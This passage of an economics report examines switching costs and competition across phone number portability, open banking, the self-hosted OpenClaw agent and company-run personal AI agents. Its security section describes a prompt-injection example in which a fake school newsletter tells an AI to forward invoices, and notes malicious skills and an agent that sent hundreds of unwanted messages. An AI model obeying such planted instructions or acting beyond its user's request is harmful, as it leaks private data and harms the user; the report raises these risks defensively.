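*Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) argues that portability may have sped up concentration in Hong Kong for a different reason. Operators there charged less for calls within their own network than for calls to other networks. Suppose calls cost 1 cent a minute within a network and 3 cents to other networks, and a customer makes 100 minutes of calls a month, divided in proportion to each network's share of users. The customer would pay 60 × 1 + 40 × 3 = 180 cents on a network with 60% of users, and 20 × 1 + 80 ×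 3 = 260 cents on a network with 20%. The discount creates a network effect, even though everyone can call everyone else. Before portability, customers of the small network might have stayed to keep their numbers. Once they could take their numbers with them, they had less reason to accept the higher bill.

Shi and colleagues support this model with data from Hong Kong, where prices fell as expected. The same could happen elsewhere, since operators in Chile responded to portability mainly by cutting the price of plans for calls within their own network. But this is not a general rule, since Wei (2013) modeled customers with different switching costs and predicted the opposite, that the large firm loses share while its average price may rise.

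These studies suggest that portability protects customers more reliably than it increases the number of providers. Mobile markets also have other barriers to entry, such as the cost of building a network. The countries in Lyons's price data averaged fewer than four operators and an HHI of about 3,790.

### One request through open banking

Number portability helps people leave a company, whereas open banking helps them use another company alongside their bank. With open banking, for example, an app can warn someone in the UK when their bank account is about to run short.

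1. The app tells Tom which data it wants, such as his balance and the past year's transactions, and he agrees.
2. The app sends him to his bank's own app or website. He logs in there and confirms the request, so the budgeting app never sees his password.
3. The bank gives the budgeting app a token, a digital key that works only for the data Tom agreed to share.
4. Whenever the app needs his balance, it sends the token to the bank's programming interface, along with a certificate that identifies the company behind the app. The bank checks that this company has permission from the financial regulator.
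5. The bank returns the balance in a standard format.

Before open banking, such apps commonly used screen scraping. Tom would have given the app his password, which the app would have used to log in as him and copy the figures from the bank's website. The bank could not easily tell the app from Tom or limit what it did. An AI agent that clicks through a bank's website with its user's password raises the same problem.

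Reading an account and paying from it require different permissions. A company registered only to read accounts cannot move money. One authorised to start payments can prepare a transfer, but Tom normally has to approve the amount and recipient with his bank each time, which would be tedious if an agent made many small payments. The UK also has variable recurring payments, which a customer approves once, with limits on size and frequency. The largest banks have to support these for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Tom could therefore let an agent move up to £200 a month into his savings without asking, but this requirement does not cover payments to other people, such as his plumber.

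Tom can withdraw his consent through the app or through his bank, which shows him a list of the companies he has connected. The app has to ask him every 90 days whether he wants to continue. Withdrawing consent stops the app from getting new data but does not automatically delete what the app has already copied.

A rented agent could use this system much as a budgeting app does. Self-hosting is harder because the regulator licenses companies, and a hobbyist running an agent at home is unlikely to have a licence. The hobbyist's agent would have to connect through a licensed company, which would then see the data. The licensing requirement protects customers from careless or dishonest apps, but it can also make self-hosted agents depend on a provider.

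### Open banking in the UK since 2017

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded in 2016 that older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Its 2017 order required the nine largest providers of current accounts in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to open their accounts to other companies through a common standard, and to fund an organisation that would write it. Several banks missed the deadline of 13 January 2018, and the CMA set new dates for them. An EU payments law that took effect the same month required other banks to give licensed companies access too.

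Open banking grew slowly at first, passing one million users in January 2020, two years after it began. By March 2025 it had 13.3 million active users, who made 31 million payments that month, according to Open Banking Limited, the organisation that maintains the standard. Those payments were still less than 1% of all UK payments.

*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, by Babina and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on new companies. It found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies by October 2021. After a country adopted one, venture capital investment in financial technology companies (fintechs) rose by about half on average. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, since countries where people trusted fintechs more were also more likely to adopt a policy. But the study's detailed British data help show how open banking could attract new companies. Consumers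 used it to get financial advice and credit, and small businesses formed relationships with new lenders.

But open banking may hurt people who don't share their data. A lender that can see most applicants' transactions may suspect that those who refuse have something to hide, and charge them more. Babina and colleagues' model predicts higher prices for customers who are costly to serve or who value their privacy.

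New companies can also attract investment without taking share from old ones. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2022 that the largest banks' share of personal current accounts had fallen from about 68% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, while new digital banks' share had grown from about 1% to 8%. Open banking probably explains little of this, because digital banks such as Monzo and Starling grew mainly by offering their own accounts and apps, which they could have done without access to other banks' data. Large banks can also use open banking, for example to show a customer's accounts at other banks in their own app. The UK figures therefore show that a rule can create a widely used way for outside companies to reach accounts, but not that it spreads the accounts across more banks.

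### The American rule and the dispute over fees

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue a full rule on how banks must provide it until October 2024. The rule required banks and card issuers to make the data available in a standardised format to customers and to third parties those customers authorised. The largest had to comply by 1 April 2026 and the smallest by 1 April 2030, according to the law firm Orrick (2025).

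Banks could not charge for access. They had to provide data as accurate as that in their own systems and publish figures on how reliably the connection worked (FinTech Global, *CFPB rethink leaves open banking compliance in limbo*, 2026). They also had to verify the customer, the consent and the third party. Third parties had to limit how they handled the data, among other duties.

A Kentucky bank and two banking groups sued the CFPB over its open banking rule in October 2024. The agency's new leadership also turned against the rule, and in August 2025 it reopened the questions of fees, security, privacy, and who may act as a consumer's representative. The judge later barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsidered it. By then the first deadline had moved to 30 June 2026, and the banks argued that they would have to spend heavily to comply with a rule that would never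 take effect, according to Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB’s open banking rule*.

Fees are the most prominent dispute. Banks say that secure interfaces are expensive to build and run, section 1033 does not forbid them to recover reasonable costs, and fintechs should not profit from this infrastructure for free. EMARKETER's *Where open banking goes next* reports that JPMorgan Chase announced it would charge for access to its customers' data. The banks' point about costs is reasonable, since somebody has to pay for the interfaces. But a bank that sets its own price can charge enough to make a rival's product unattractive, and customers can't shop around for access to an account they already have.

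The CFPB seems to be planning a compromise. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) reported in June that banks would have to answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest. These charges could affect agents more than older apps. A budgeting app that checks an account once a day makes about 30 requests a month, while an agent that checks every hour makes about 720. If the first 100 requests each month were free, the budgeting app would pay nothing and the agent would pay for 620.

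The question of who counts as a customer's representative could matter even more. The CFPB might give access only to companies that owe the customer something like a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray* notes that even then, some agents and trustees would keep a right of access, so banks would still need a secure way to share data. An ordinary company that rents out AI agents might not qualify for access.

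In early August 2026, the CFPB sent its new proposal to the White House for a review that ordinarily takes up to 90 days, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). The proposal was not yet public, and the agency had to take public comment on it before issuing a final rule, so banks were unlikely to face an enforceable federal duty before 2027. More litigation may follow, since experts cited in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fees.

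In the meantime, banks continue to share data, but by private agreement. According to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*, many banks have signed deals with Plaid and other data aggregators, which connect to many banks and charge apps for access. These deals replace some screen scraping with safer connections. However, a small app may then depend on an aggregator as well as on the banks, and either could raise its price or end the arrangement. New York legislators introduced their own version of section 1033 in March 2026, but it was still in committee in June.

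### Why some of these rules worked

A phone number is a short string of digits that every network uses, so regulators could say exactly what had to move. Open banking covers more information, but balances and transactions are similar enough across banks to fit a common format. General rights to data are harder to use. EU privacy law lets people request a copy of much of their personal data, but it does not require another company to accept the copy or make it useful. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik et al., 2025) argues that portability laws still mainly serve the companies that hold the data. It favors letting people keep their data in a secure space they control. An agent's memory of its user has no agreed format yet, so it is more like the personal data covered by these general rights than like a phone number.

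The effective rules also named the companies that had to act. Chen and colleagues point out that no American carrier could have offered portability alone, because both the old carrier and the new one had to take part. The CMA's order required nine banks to adopt and pay for a common standard, so an app did not have to negotiate a separate technical format with each bank.

Deadlines helped because companies that benefit from lock-in have little reason to hurry. In August 1998, Hong Kong's regulator ordered all operators to offer number portability by 1 March 1999. It also issued a code of practice and technical specifications, and set out how companies would recover their costs, according to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper. The American banking rule had deadlines too, but they stopped being binding when the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule. That setback need not be permanent,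 since the FCC postponed mobile number portability more than once before it began in 2003.

A regulator also has to keep checking after the start date. A bank can technically comply with an interface that often fails, just as British phone companies complied while taking 25 days to move a number. The American rule's requirement to publish performance figures could therefore be valuable if it survives.

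Porting speed is the only condition for success with much statistical support. The other conditions come from comparing a few cases that differ in many ways. They are also not enough on their own, because the EU's messaging rule names Meta, sets deadlines and has the European Commission to enforce it, but few people use the cross-app messaging it requires. An important difference is that messaging between WhatsApp and another app works only if both people opt in, whereas someone can move a phone number or connect an app to a bank account without their friends doing anything.

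## OpenClaw, a personal agent that users run themselves

OpenClaw is the best-known self-hosted personal AI agent. It runs on the user's own computer and can get access to their mail, files and messages, which is much wider than the limited access to a bank account that open banking gives outside companies. It is free, and anyone may copy or change it. It spread quickly in early 2026, but users normally still rent the language model behind it, and running it safely takes more work than most people can manage.

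### What runs at home

Suppose Nadia wants to know when her children's school emails about homework, which is one of OpenClaw's own examples.

1. Nadia writes her request to the agent in Telegram, a chat app.
2. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives the message on her home computer. It adds her instruction files and the agent's notes about her, and sends everything to a language model.
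3. The model picks each next step, such as searching the inbox for the school's address, and OpenClaw carries it out.
4. OpenClaw saves the standing request in a text file. It checks for work every 30 minutes and writes to Nadia in Telegram when it finds something.

United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that the agent's memory consists of plain files on the user's disk. Nadia can open and edit them. OpenClaw's documentation lists AGENTS.md, which holds operating instructions, and SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona, boundaries and tone. USER.md holds facts about Nadia, such as which child is in which class. The model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw sends it these files each time.

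Users can add skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, such as using a certain accounting program. People share them on a site called ClawHub.

| Part | Where it usually runs | How the user replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | User's computer | Install another agent |
| Instructions and memory | User's computer | Copy or edit the text files |
| Skills | User's computer, after a download | Download or write others |
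| Language model | A model company's servers | Change a setting and pay another company |
| Chat app | A messaging company's servers | Connect a different app |
| Mail and calendar | A mail host's servers | Move the data to another host |

Nadia therefore controls the software and the memory, but the model company still receives the text of the school's emails. She could avoid this by running an open-weight model at home.

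Moving the agent to a new computer is fairly easy. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* advises users to treat the files as private memory and keep a backup. Users have had to copy login credentials, past conversations and downloaded skills separately because they are in other folders, but OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) introduced full backups. Moving to a different agent is harder because there is no agreed format for memory. But the notes are in ordinary language, so a rival agent could probably use most of them.

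### From a home project to a foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. He changed its name several times, once after a trademark complaint from the AI company Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By mid-February, 600 people had contributed code, according to Willison (2026).

On 15 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger would join the company to work on personal agents. OpenClaw would move to a foundation and OpenAI would continue to support it, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote in a post that OpenClaw could become a huge company but that he didn't want to build one. He wanted to make an agent "that even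 my mum can use", which he thought would require the newest models and more research on safety.

The foundation, an American non-profit, launched in July 2026. OpenClaw named the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major donor. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions and also leads an OpenAI team that works on improving the software. This gives OpenAI considerable influence over a project that also works with its competitors' models. The licence limits that influence, since anyone unhappy with the foundation can legally copy the code and continue developing it under another name.

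Version 2.0 followed on 30 August, with code from 933 people. It added shared workspaces for teams and sessions that run on cloud computers. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes this as a move from a personal agent towards a product for companies. Business software companies have also become more involved. Microsoft built a workplace agent on OpenClaw's code, and *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) announced Red Hat's support in September.

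### How many people use it?

News reports often measured OpenClaw's growth in GitHub stars, which are bookmarks on the site that hosts its code. OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by mid-February, but anyone can star a project with one click, without installing it.

The foundation's own figure, 4.5 million "new claws" a week, isn't a much better measure of how many people use OpenClaw. A claw is an agent, and one person can create many, try them for an hour and delete them. The foundation did not say how many remained in use.

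Franzen reports that search data suggest public interest in OpenClaw had cooled substantially by the end of August from its peak in March. Searches tend to fall once people know what a product is, so use may have held up better. Development certainly did, since 569 of the 933 contributors to version 2.0 were new to the project. In late 2026, OpenClaw is an active project with strong institutional support, but its number of regular users is unknown.

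### The same files in Meta's Muse

OpenClaw's design has also reached people who never installed it. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that runs on Meta's servers, and people installed it about 2.8 million times in the first 12 days. 华尔街见闻's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that software founder Ansh Nanda asked Muse to compare its files with OpenClaw's public code. Muse reported that it had files with the same names, including SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and USER.md, and that the main sentences of its SOUL.md matched OpenClaw's template almost word for word.

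Meta largely confirmed the chatbot's description of its own files, which is weak evidence by itself. ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026) reports that Nat Friedman, who leads product work at Meta's AI laboratory, acknowledged that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" Muse. When someone asked about the matching names and text, he replied that Steinberger "got those things exactly right". He also said that Meta had built Muse from scratch, but nobody outside Meta has been able to check that claim by comparing the programs.

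Friedman had bought several hundred small Mac computers for his team after trying OpenClaw in January. Meta wanted to build a similar agent that was safe and easy enough for billions of people to use. An open project can therefore help a large provider by showing which design works. But if more companies adopt the same files and let users export them, moving an agent's memory between companies could become easier.

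### Setting it up

In May 2026, MajorGeeks' *OpenClaw 2026.5.7* warned that Windows users could not install OpenClaw with one click. They had to install another program, Node.js, then install OpenClaw by typing commands, go through its setup process and check that the gateway was running. Version 2.0 made this easier. It looks for AI subscriptions and models the user already has, and lets them finish the setup by talking to the agent.

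Even so, somebody has to keep the computer running. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user describes running OpenClaw on a small home device. The agent set up a new disk with almost no help. But when the device needed a new operating system, the user had to find an old laptop, search for commands and install it by hand.

One of the project's maintainers warned early on that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for people who couldn't use a command line. Easier installation may therefore bring in the users least able to protect themselves.

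### The security record

The main danger comes from combining access to private data, contact with untrusted content, and the ability to send messages. Suppose someone sends Nadia an email that looks like a school newsletter but contains an instruction for any AI reading it to forward her latest invoices to an outside address. The model may treat the instruction as Nadia's. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can affect rented agents as well as self-hosted ones.

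Self-hosting adds problems of its own, and several appeared within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular:

- **Exposed installations.** At the end of January 2026, the security company Censys found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet. Many may still have required a password, so this doesn't mean that attackers could control all of them.
- **A serious flaw.** The vulnerability CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker take over an installation if its owner opened a malicious link. The project released a fix at the end of January, but owners had to install it.
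- **Malicious skills.** In early February, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Cisco's researchers tested one skill that sent data to an outside server without the user knowing.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Mijares Torres mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. In March, China restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state companies and banks.

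The project has since put a lot of work into security. Franzen concludes that version 2.0 offers most of the protections that people had looked for in alternatives, but leaves some of them off by default, including the sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer. The defaults matter because people who don't understand a setting will probably leave it alone.

A company that runs agents for millions of people can fix a flaw for all of them at once. Large mail hosts have a similar advantage of size in filtering spam. A breach at such a company could also expose millions of people at once, whereas an attacker has to find home installations separately. But a program can do that search automatically over the internet, so thousands of home installations with the same unfixed flaw are not much harder to attack than one.

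### Hosted versions

Companies soon offered to do this work. In February 2026 the founder of ai.com, who had paid $70 million for the domain, promised a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, because people could only reserve a username. Two larger companies in China, Tencent and Z.ai, later announced services based on OpenClaw.

Users give up different amounts of control depending on what they rent. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a rented server still chooses the model, the skills and when to update. The server company could read the files, but the user can copy them and leave. A fully managed service usually makes these choices itself. It also holds the credentials for the user's mailbox and calendar, and it can raise its price, drop support for a chat app or shut down.

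A user's ability to leave a host depends mainly on whether it lets them download the agent's files, which would let them continue on another host or at home with much of the same memory. Without those files, free software gives them little protection, because they can run the same program but have to teach it everything again.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw instead makes OpenClaw easier to set up on the user's own hardware. One command installs it together with NVIDIA's open models and a security layer. The user gives up much less control, but needs a computer powerful enough to run the model.

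### Switching between models

Choosing a model is much easier than choosing a host. OpenClaw works with models from many companies, and users can switch models without losing the agent's files. *Agents Unleashed*, an overview from early 2026, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B as the defaults, with models from Google, OpenAI and others as alternatives.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied how app developers make this choice on OpenRouter, a marketplace where they can buy access to many companies' models through one account. New models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some releases mostly took demand from existing models, while others mostly brought in new demand. Many apps used several models at once, which suggests that their developers found different models good at different things.

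These findings fit a market in which several model companies can survive. People gain little from others using the same language model, so b is small in the share model, and switching costs are low too. Shares should then depend mainly on quality, price and taste. However, OpenRouter's customers are the buyers most able to switch, since people use such a marketplace to make switching easy. Someone who uses the agent that came with their phone may never see which model it calls. Fradkin's results therefore probably describe OpenClaw users much better than most other people, whom they fit poorly.

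A market with low switching costs can still have few sellers if only a few companies can make a good enough model.

### What a month of use costs

Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose Nadia's agent does ten tasks a day with eight steps each, and makes its 48 half-hourly checks. That is 128 requests a day, or 3,840 in a 30-day month. If each request contains 13,000 tokens of instructions, notes and conversation, and each reply is 250 tokens long, the model reads about 50 million tokens a month and writes about one million.

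The table compares the cost of running this on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when OpenClaw was growing fastest, on DeepSeek V3.2, a cheap model, and on a $2,000 home computer that lasts three years. The computer processes 500 input tokens a second and generates 20. It draws 150 watts when working and 10 when idle, and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Option | Price per million tokens, February 2026 | Monthly cost |
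|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 read, $25 written | about $275 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 read, $0.42 written | about $14 |
| Home computer | none | about $58, of which $2 is electricity |

Both companies discounted text that the model had recently processed, so the first two bills could be considerably lower. The number of steps and the length of each request also vary a lot between users.

The half-hourly checks account for more than a third of the requests and about $103 of the $275. If Nadia used DeepSeek for the checks and Claude for the tasks, she would pay about $177. Users whose agent can call several models therefore have a good reason to use more than one, even if one model is better at everything.

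The home computer costs four times as much as the cheap hosted model, partly because it would work for only about 41 of the month's 720 hours. A company can keep its machines busy with other people's requests, an economy of scale that a household can't match. But if Nadia already owns a suitable computer, she would pay only about $2 more a month.

Users can also pay by subscription. OpenClaw's installation guide from early 2026 recommended Anthropic's plans at $100 or $200 a month. At list prices, Nadia's use would cost nearly three times as much as the cheaper plan. Model companies set flat fees expecting most customers to use less than their limit, and an agent that works day and night undermines that assumption. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw and similar outside programs under its ordinary subscription limits, so their users had to pay separately. OpenClaw 2.0 can still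 connect to a Claude subscription, but Anthropic decides what the subscription covers. A company that sells both a model and an agent could use such terms to favour its own agent.

Prices are falling quickly for anyone who doesn't need the newest model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $275 in February would cost about $32 by December. Nadia would save less if she kept upgrading to the best model or gave a cheaper agent more to do.

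Even $14 a month puts OpenClaw at a disadvantage against a free product. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta expects the vast majority of Muse's users to need only the free tier, with heavy users' subscriptions helping to pay for computing. OpenClaw's foundation has no such income, so each household has to pay for its own model.

### Running the model at home

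Whether a home computer can run a model depends first on memory. A common way of compressing models stores each parameter in four bits, so a billion parameters take half a gigabyte. At that size, Llama 3.3 70B needs about 35 gigabytes, which is too much for most gaming graphics cards but fits in a desktop whose processor and graphics chip share 64 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek V3.2, also open-weight, has about 670 billion parameters and needs roughly 335 gigabytes, and very few households have a computer with that much memory.

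Home computers therefore run smaller, weaker models than the best open-weight ones, which trail the leading models by some months. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one high-end gaming card could run open models that matched the benchmark scores of the best models from six to twelve months earlier. If that gap has stayed about the same, a good home computer in December 2026 can run a model roughly as capable as the ones that made OpenClaw popular.

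Speed matters less for an agent than for a chatbot. At the speeds assumed above, one of Nadia's eight-step tasks would take about five minutes. That is tedious if she is waiting for an answer but fine if the agent is reading school emails overnight.

Security is a better reason to keep renting. OpenClaw's early guide recommended Opus partly because it resisted prompt injection better. A small model might sort Nadia's mail just as accurately and still be easier to trick into forwarding it. She could limit the damage by letting the home model read mail but not send it, and by requiring her approval for anything else the agent does.

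Large open-weight models can also protect people who never run one at home. Any company with enough hardware can rent out DeepSeek V3.2, so a host that raised its price would soon lose customers to others offering the same model. This keeps the hosting market open, but it depends on developers continuing to release strong models. If they stopped, users could keep using existing models, but these would fall further and further behind newer ones.

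## Company-run agents and the cost of leaving them

OpenClaw's users have to keep a computer running, install security fixes and pay for a language model. Most people who want a personal AI agent will probably rent one instead. Colville (2026) wrote in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all released agents for ordinary consumers since the middle of the year. Starting with one takes minutes, but each month of use adds memories, permissions and connected accounts that the user may have to recreate after changing provider.

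### The agents on offer in late 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that helps users meet their goals and also suggests ideas to them. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) reported that each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on a company's servers. This setup is a little like running OpenClaw on a rented server, except that Meta controls the software. Muse reached the EU in December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

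Meta's larger competitors also have products that can bring users to their agents.

| Company | Agent | Existing products |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| OpenAI | Dots | ChatGPT |
| Google | Gemini Spark | Android, Chrome, Gmail |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Windows, Word, Outlook |
| Apple | Siri | iPhone, Mac |
| xAI | Grok Bot | X |

Start-ups such as Instinct have to compete without a phone, browser or social network of their own.

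EMARKETER's *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* (2026) argued in July that rivals can't match the billions of Apple devices in use or the redesigned Siri's close connection to the personal data on them. In November, however, Colville still described Apple as struggling to make Siri workable.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer used it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, which showed that just over 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and just over 3 million gave it at least one instruction a week.

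Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising, so it may rely more on subscriptions or fees from purchases. Most users pay nothing for now, which fits the usual pattern of low early prices for products that are hard to switch away from. However, many online services start out free for other reasons.

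### What the 84% figure measures

*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together have over 84% of the market. The figure comes from a press report on May 2026 data from Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people use apps and websites.

Three companies with a combined share of 84% would add at least 2,352 points to the HHI, the total if each held 28% (3 × 28²). Nolan (2026), in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end*, gave shares of 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude. These add about 3,030 points, well into the highly concentrated range. The remaining companies would add at most about 130 points if none has a larger share than Anthropic.

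However, the data cover AI assistants in general. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures shares by unique users across mobile apps and the web, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts as much as someone who lets it run their calendar. The Autorité uses "AI agent" broadly, because chatbots have gradually gained the ability to act. The Autorité's 84% is therefore a good guide to who has the most chatbot users, but it doesn't show how many people have given any of these products standing access to their accounts.

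Other measures also suggest a concentrated market, though the leading companies differ. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Claude may do worse on this measure because much of its growth came from its website.

Gemini's share is also uncertain. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* puts ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users. If that is 46.4% of the total, Gemini's 27.7% is about 660 million, but Google claimed more than 900 million that month. Using Google's figure would reduce ChatGPT's share to about 42% and raise Gemini's to 34%. The three companies' contribution to the HHI would hardly change, at about 3,040.

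Even if all 10 million Muse accounts were active every month, they would make up about 0.4% of the users in Sensor Tower's count. Muse's share would be much larger in a count of people whose agent has standing access to their accounts. That count would better show whether personal agents are consolidating, and OpenClaw might also appear in it.

### Why starting is easier than growing

A new agent company can build on many existing models. The Autorité notes that Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 and Google's more than 200. Amazon and Apple use other companies' models in their assistants, although they could presumably afford to rely on their own. A start-up can do the same and spend its money making the agent easier to use or better at a particular job.

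This makes the start-up dependent on its supplier, which may also sell a competing agent. The supplier can raise its price, change how the model behaves or forbid customers from using the model's output to develop a rival. Governments can also restrict access to models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its most capable models, and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A European agent that relied solely on one of those models would have stopped working. Using several models reduces this risk, as does using open-weight models, but the Autorité doubts that open-weight models will always be good enough to compete.

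Reaching users is often a bigger obstacle than model quality, as one company told the Autorité. Suppose Google and a start-up both offer an agent that answers email. Google can put a button in Gmail, while the start-up needs people to hear about its agent, install it and connect their mailbox. If half of the remaining potential users drop out at each of these three steps, one in eight will use the start-up's agent.

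Companies that make phone software, messaging apps and office software all have this advantage. More than seven in ten French smartphone owners use Android, which can come with Google's assistant preinstalled. WhatsApp, where people can use Meta's older assistant in a conversation, has about 3 billion users. Microsoft can place Copilot inside Word and Excel, where people already write documents and work on budgets.

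An agent that comes with other software may also work better with that software. Companies told the Autorité that outside agents can often connect to an office package but may get less access to its documents, calendar and mail, offer fewer functions and be harder to set up. The package owner's agent would then work better even if both agents used the same model.

Offering an agent for free is expensive too. The Autorité cites an estimate that the average complex task would cost $1.20 to run in 2026. At that price, a start-up with 100,000 free users, each requesting ten such tasks a month, would spend $1.2 million a month. A large company can pay for this with profits from other products.

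These barriers did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which owned a phone operating system or an office suite. The Autorité says OpenAI owes its position largely to being first. Anthropic reached many business users through other companies' products, including Slack and Microsoft 365. The Autorité thinks newcomers may benefit because agents don't seem to have direct network effects, although large agents could still attract more software developers and advertisers.

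ChatGPT's share has fallen steadily since September 2025. EMARKETER attributes the decline mainly to competitors that own other popular products. That explanation fits Gemini, but not Claude, whose share of American users more than tripled even though Anthropic has no comparable set of products. In comments to the Autorité, the International Center for Law & Economics questioned the assumption that AI markets will develop like earlier digital platforms, and Claude's growth supports its doubts. But Anthropic already had one of the best models available, which few start-ups have.

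Meta was new to this kind of agent but already had billions of users, so Muse's growth doesn't contradict the Autorité's finding. It would be useful to know how many Muse users came from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. A start-up that gained 10 million accounts in six weeks would be much better evidence that newcomers can grow.

### What a search experiment found about defaults

Companies with popular products can make their own agent the default. In 2025 the economists Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues tested how much defaults matter for search engines. Their paper, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, describes a field experiment with American desktop users, in which they treated randomly chosen groups of Google users differently:

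- Some had to choose a search engine. This raised the share of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, by only 1.1 percentage points.
- Some received an offer of money to use Bing for two weeks. Among those who accepted, opinions of Bing improved, and 33% preferred to keep using it afterwards.
- Others had their default changed from Google to Bing, and many never changed it back.

The small effect in the first group suggests that the effort of switching wasn't what kept most people with Google. Many thought Bing was worse than it was until they tried it. Others paid too little attention to change their default. Using these results in a model of the market, the economists estimated that Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort, but that the average user would gain only about $6 a year.

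People who accepted money to try Bing may have been less attached to Google than those who refused, so the 33% doesn't apply to all Google users. The 15 points come from the model, and nobody has observed a change of that size.

People will probably be more reluctant to switch agents than search engines. Trying another search engine takes seconds, whereas trying another agent properly means giving it access to a mailbox and calendar. A new agent is also likely to be at its worst during a two-week trial, because it has had little time to learn what the user wants.

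On the other hand, people may pay more attention to their agent than to their search engine. A poor search result wastes a few seconds, but someone whose agent books the wrong flight will notice and may look for another agent. Many people also haven't chosen an agent yet, so a screen that asks them to pick one before they form a habit could have more effect than it had on longtime Google users. The experiment suggests that the screen would help more if people could also try the alternatives.

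### Do people use more than one?

Multi-homing, or using several agents at once, would make defaults less important, because someone could keep the agent on their phone and still use another. The Autorité says people often do this, helped by free versions and by agents that specialise in particular tasks. But *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) found that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another large provider.

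These claims conflict less than they seem to. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* presents Sensor Tower data as evidence that users move freely between assistants. People with the ChatGPT app were 2.37 times as likely as the general population to use Claude. But if 3% of the population used Claude, only about 7% of people with the ChatGPT app did. The article also says that Claude received 2.1% of the visits people made directly after leaving ChatGPT's website over six months, and 3.2% in the latest month. So using several assistants was probably still uncommon at the end of 2025 but became more common in 2026.

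Two agents are harder to use together than two chatbots, because both may change the same calendar. The Autorité considers it possible that each person will settle on one main agent, which would make it much more important that people can take their data with them when they switch.

### What an agent accumulates

Suppose Omar has rented an agent for a year. The table lists what the agent has gathered and what he could take to another.

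| What has accumulated | Example | Can Omar take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | His daughter's shoe size | Yes, as text |
| Preferences | Aisle seats on long flights | Yes, as text |
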